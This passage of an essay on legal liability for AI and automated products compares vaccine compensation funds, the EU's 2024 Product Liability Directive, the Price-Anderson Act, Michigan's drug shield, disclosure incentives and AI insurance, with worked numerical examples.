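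People who dislike the result can reject it and sue, but *Bruesewitz* made this right much less useful. The Court ruled that the 1986 law bars claims that a maker should have designed a safer vaccine. Patients can still sue on other grounds, such as a badly made batch.

For COVID-19 vaccines, the government used a different fund with much the same protection for makers, who are immune except for willful misconduct. That fund gives people one year to file and doesn't pay their lawyers. By mid-2025, people had filed about 14,000 COVID-19 claims, and only a few dozen had received any money. Creating a fund therefore doesn't ensure that injured people get paid, and a fund that rejects or ignores nearly everyone is close to an ordinary liability shield.

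### Why the levy matters

The vaccine tax is the same for a good vaccine and a bad one, so it gives makers no reason to improve. This does limited harm with vaccines because the FDA reviews each one before sale and monitors it afterward. A fund for a product with little review would need a levy that rises with the injuries each maker's products cause.

Suppose a fund charges each maker a mix of its own claims, with weight $z$, and its share of the industry's average. If the maker has a share $m$ of the market, preventing a dollar of harm saves it

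$$z + (1 - z)\,m$$

dollars. With a flat levy, $z$ is zero, and a maker with a tenth of the market saves 10 cents. The maker in the earlier sensor example would act only if it saved more than 80 cents, so $z$ would have to be above about 78%.

Luck strongly affects the safety records of small makers. A maker that should expect one death a year has a 37% chance of a year with none and a 26% chance of a year with two or more. A fund that relied mostly on one year's record would punish and reward small makers largely at random. Averaging over several years helps, but it delays the penalty for a maker whose latest software is dangerous.

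In 2019, the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a scheme for cars that avoids the flat levy. Makers would pay for all bodily injuries arising from the operation of their highly automated cars, whether or not the cars were defective, and victims would give up most lawsuits in return. The scheme would begin once such cars made up 25% of registered vehicles. Until then, while the technology is least proven, ordinary law would apply.

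### Making a defect easier to prove

The European Union has kept lawsuits and made them easier to win. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law that already made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, even if they had been careful. But under the old law, injured people had to prove the defect and that it caused their injury, which is hard when the product is a program with millions of parameters and the manufacturer holds the records.

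The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It exempts free, open-source software developed outside a business. A maker is liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. It can't limit this liability in its terms of service, as Doctronic tried to do.

The directive makes it easier for injured people to prove that a product was defective. Suppose a patient's insulin app recommends a dose that puts her in the hospital. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the app was defective. It also presumes a defect if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

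Even with the records, the injured patient may be unable to prove her case, because nobody can explain why the model chose that dose. If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect was likely. The court then presumes the defect, the link to her injury or both, and the maker can try to prove otherwise.

The effect on makers is roughly the reverse of a safe harbor, because breaking a safety rule counts against them but following one doesn't protect them. Careful testing and keeping logs become more valuable because they give a maker evidence to show a court, and a maker that can't produce evidence risks losing the case. Under the directive, makers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defense for some products.

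When victims have trouble proving their case, makers have less reason to take care, just as they do under a partial shield. If a law makes the maker fully liable but only 30% of victims can prove their case, the maker expects to pay for only 30% of the harm. In the sensor example, it would leave out the $40 sensor. If 85% of victims could prove their case, it would fit the sensor, even though the liability rule had not changed.

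Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*), and it applies only to products put on the market after that date. Courts may take years to decide the first cases, so nobody can yet measure whether the directive has slowed sales or improved safety. Companies get nearly the same rules in all 27 countries, because the directive generally forbids states from being stricter or more lenient.

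### The law Europe dropped

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people who sued over carelessness by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission removed the proposal from its work program in February 2025, and Bauer finds no successor.

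The gap affects people injured when a sound product is misused. If a hospital runs a diagnostic program on patients it wasn't meant for, the maker may have done nothing wrong, and the new product rules don't help the patient sue the hospital. The rules also don't cover people who lose a job or a loan because of biased software, since they apply mainly to injury, property damage and lost data. Both groups have to rely on their own country's ordinary rules about fault and proof.

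### Protection that ends on a date

Lawmakers sometimes make a shield temporary to limit the harm it can do. A well-known American example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear power. Insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, too little to reassure companies considering building one. Congress limited the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of government money for victims. It intended both measures to last ten years, until the insurance market had grown.

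Congress originally meant the Act's protection to last ten years. It has renewed the Act several times, most recently in 2024, and the protection now runs until the end of 2065, 108 years after it began. Companies plan around a liability shield, so they have strong reasons to fight for its renewal. Victims of a future accident can't lobby against it because they don't yet know who they are.

The Act did improve as Congress renewed it, and taxpayers no longer fund the second layer of coverage. Each reactor's owner now carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, up to about $16 billion in total. Owners therefore have a financial reason to care how well their competitors run their plants. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, so the second layer has never been needed.

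The nuclear scheme also solves the supplier problem that drove DuPont away from implants, because a plant's insurance covers its suppliers and gives victims a single source of payment. A similar rule for robots could protect the start-up's sensor supplier while keeping a large pool of money for victims. But it would work only if the industry's companies could afford to cover one another's liabilities.

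### Protection that lapses if a company hides something

Michigan tried this with medicines. From 1996, people there generally couldn't sue over an FDA-approved drug unless its maker had intentionally withheld information from the agency that would have kept the drug off the market. This looks like a good bargain, since it gives certainty only to honest companies.

The exception proved very hard to use. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that a patient couldn't ask a jury to decide whether a company had deceived the FDA, and could sue only if the agency itself had found deception. Under that ruling, the exception depended on a busy regulator deciding to accuse a company of fraud long after the drug had been approved. Another appeals court disagreed in a case about the diabetes drug Rezulin, and the Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, leaving the disagreement unresolved. Michigan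 repealed the protection in 2023.

A condition like this can also go wrong if it punishes the wrong thing. Suppose a shield is worth $G$ to a company, and the company loses it after any serious incident. Reporting an incident costs the company $G$. If it hides the incident instead, there is a chance $d$ that someone finds out, and it then loses the shield and pays a penalty $P$. Honesty is the cheaper choice only if

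$$d\,(G + P) > G.$$

If a liability shield is worth $50 million to a company and one hidden incident in five comes to light, the penalty for hiding an incident must exceed $200 million to deter it. Few regulators impose fines that large. Cruise's fines for failing to disclose that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian totaled about 1% of that amount.

The result changes if the company keeps its shield after reporting an incident and loses it only for hiding one. Reporting might then cost $5 million in bad publicity, while a one-in-five chance of losing the $50 million shield would cost $10 million on average. Even with no fine, the company would do better to report. The regulator can still restrict the product for safety reasons, but an expensive restriction would again weaken the incentive to report.

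### Protection that begins only after results

An evidence gate would withhold legal protection until a product has built up a safety record in use. A carmaker, for example, might face ordinary lawsuits until its cars had driven a stated distance with few injuries, and then get limited protection. None of the AI bills in California, Ohio, Minnesota or the US Senate includes such a gate, so there is little experience to judge the idea by.

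The main objection is that companies want protection most at the start, when they have the least evidence and money. A shield that arrives after 100 million miles won't help a start-up raise money for its first hundred cars. This objection is strong if fear of lawsuits is what stops the company, as it was for DuPont, but weaker for driverless cars, since Waymo built its business without such a shield.

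The protection would also need to lapse after major software changes, and regulators would have the same difficulty as Utah in deciding which changes count as major.

A modest version might limit only punitive damages, which made up $200 million of the $243 million verdict against Tesla and are much harder to predict than the cost of an injury. The limit could spare companies with strong safety records that uncertainty while their victims still received full compensation. But a low average injury rate doesn't excuse a company that knew about a particular danger and ignored it, so the limit would need an exception for concealment. Michigan's experience suggests letting a jury apply that exception.

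### What insurers will cover

Insurance can make a new product easier to buy, because a buyer such as a hospital knows that someone can pay if it fails. But insurers have become more cautious about AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced clauses that insurers can use to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. An ordinary policy may therefore no longer cover a business's chatbot.

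Some insurers sell separate cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, paying when a model does worse than its maker promised. It assesses the model first, so the policy is also some evidence to a buyer that an outsider has examined the model. Bauer argues more generally that even a large policy is no evidence of quality if the insurer doesn't monitor the company.

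Doctronic says it has bought a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its prescribing software, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Malpractice insurance normally covers a licensed professional, and Stanford's Michelle Mello told Marketplace that courts haven't yet worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor. Utah preserved patients' right to sue, but a liability policy generally pays only when the company is legally responsible, so a patient could lose the case and receive nothing from the policy.

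Pricing such a policy is mostly guesswork at first. Suppose the software has renewed 10,000 prescriptions without a claim, and a serious mistake would cost $500,000. By the rule of three, the rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, an expected cost of $150 per renewal. Doctronic charges patients $4. To lower that upper limit to 40 cents, the insurer would need 3.75 million renewals without a claim. In practice, insurers borrow figures from similar risks, such as refills by ordinary clinics, and limit how much the policy pays, so a low premium may only reflect a low policy limit.

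*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for robots, asking whom a patient should blame, and how to collect damages, if a highly autonomous surgical robot removes a healthy organ. Britain could answer those questions for cars partly because it already required every driver to have insurance, but the owner of a household robot usually doesn't need any.

Britain also restricts what insurers can exclude from coverage. The insurer of a self-driving car can refuse to pay its customer for an injury caused by forbidden changes to the software, or by the customer's failure to install a safety update they knew about. If the car hits a pedestrian for the same reason, the insurer has to pay the pedestrian and can then try to recover the money from the customer.
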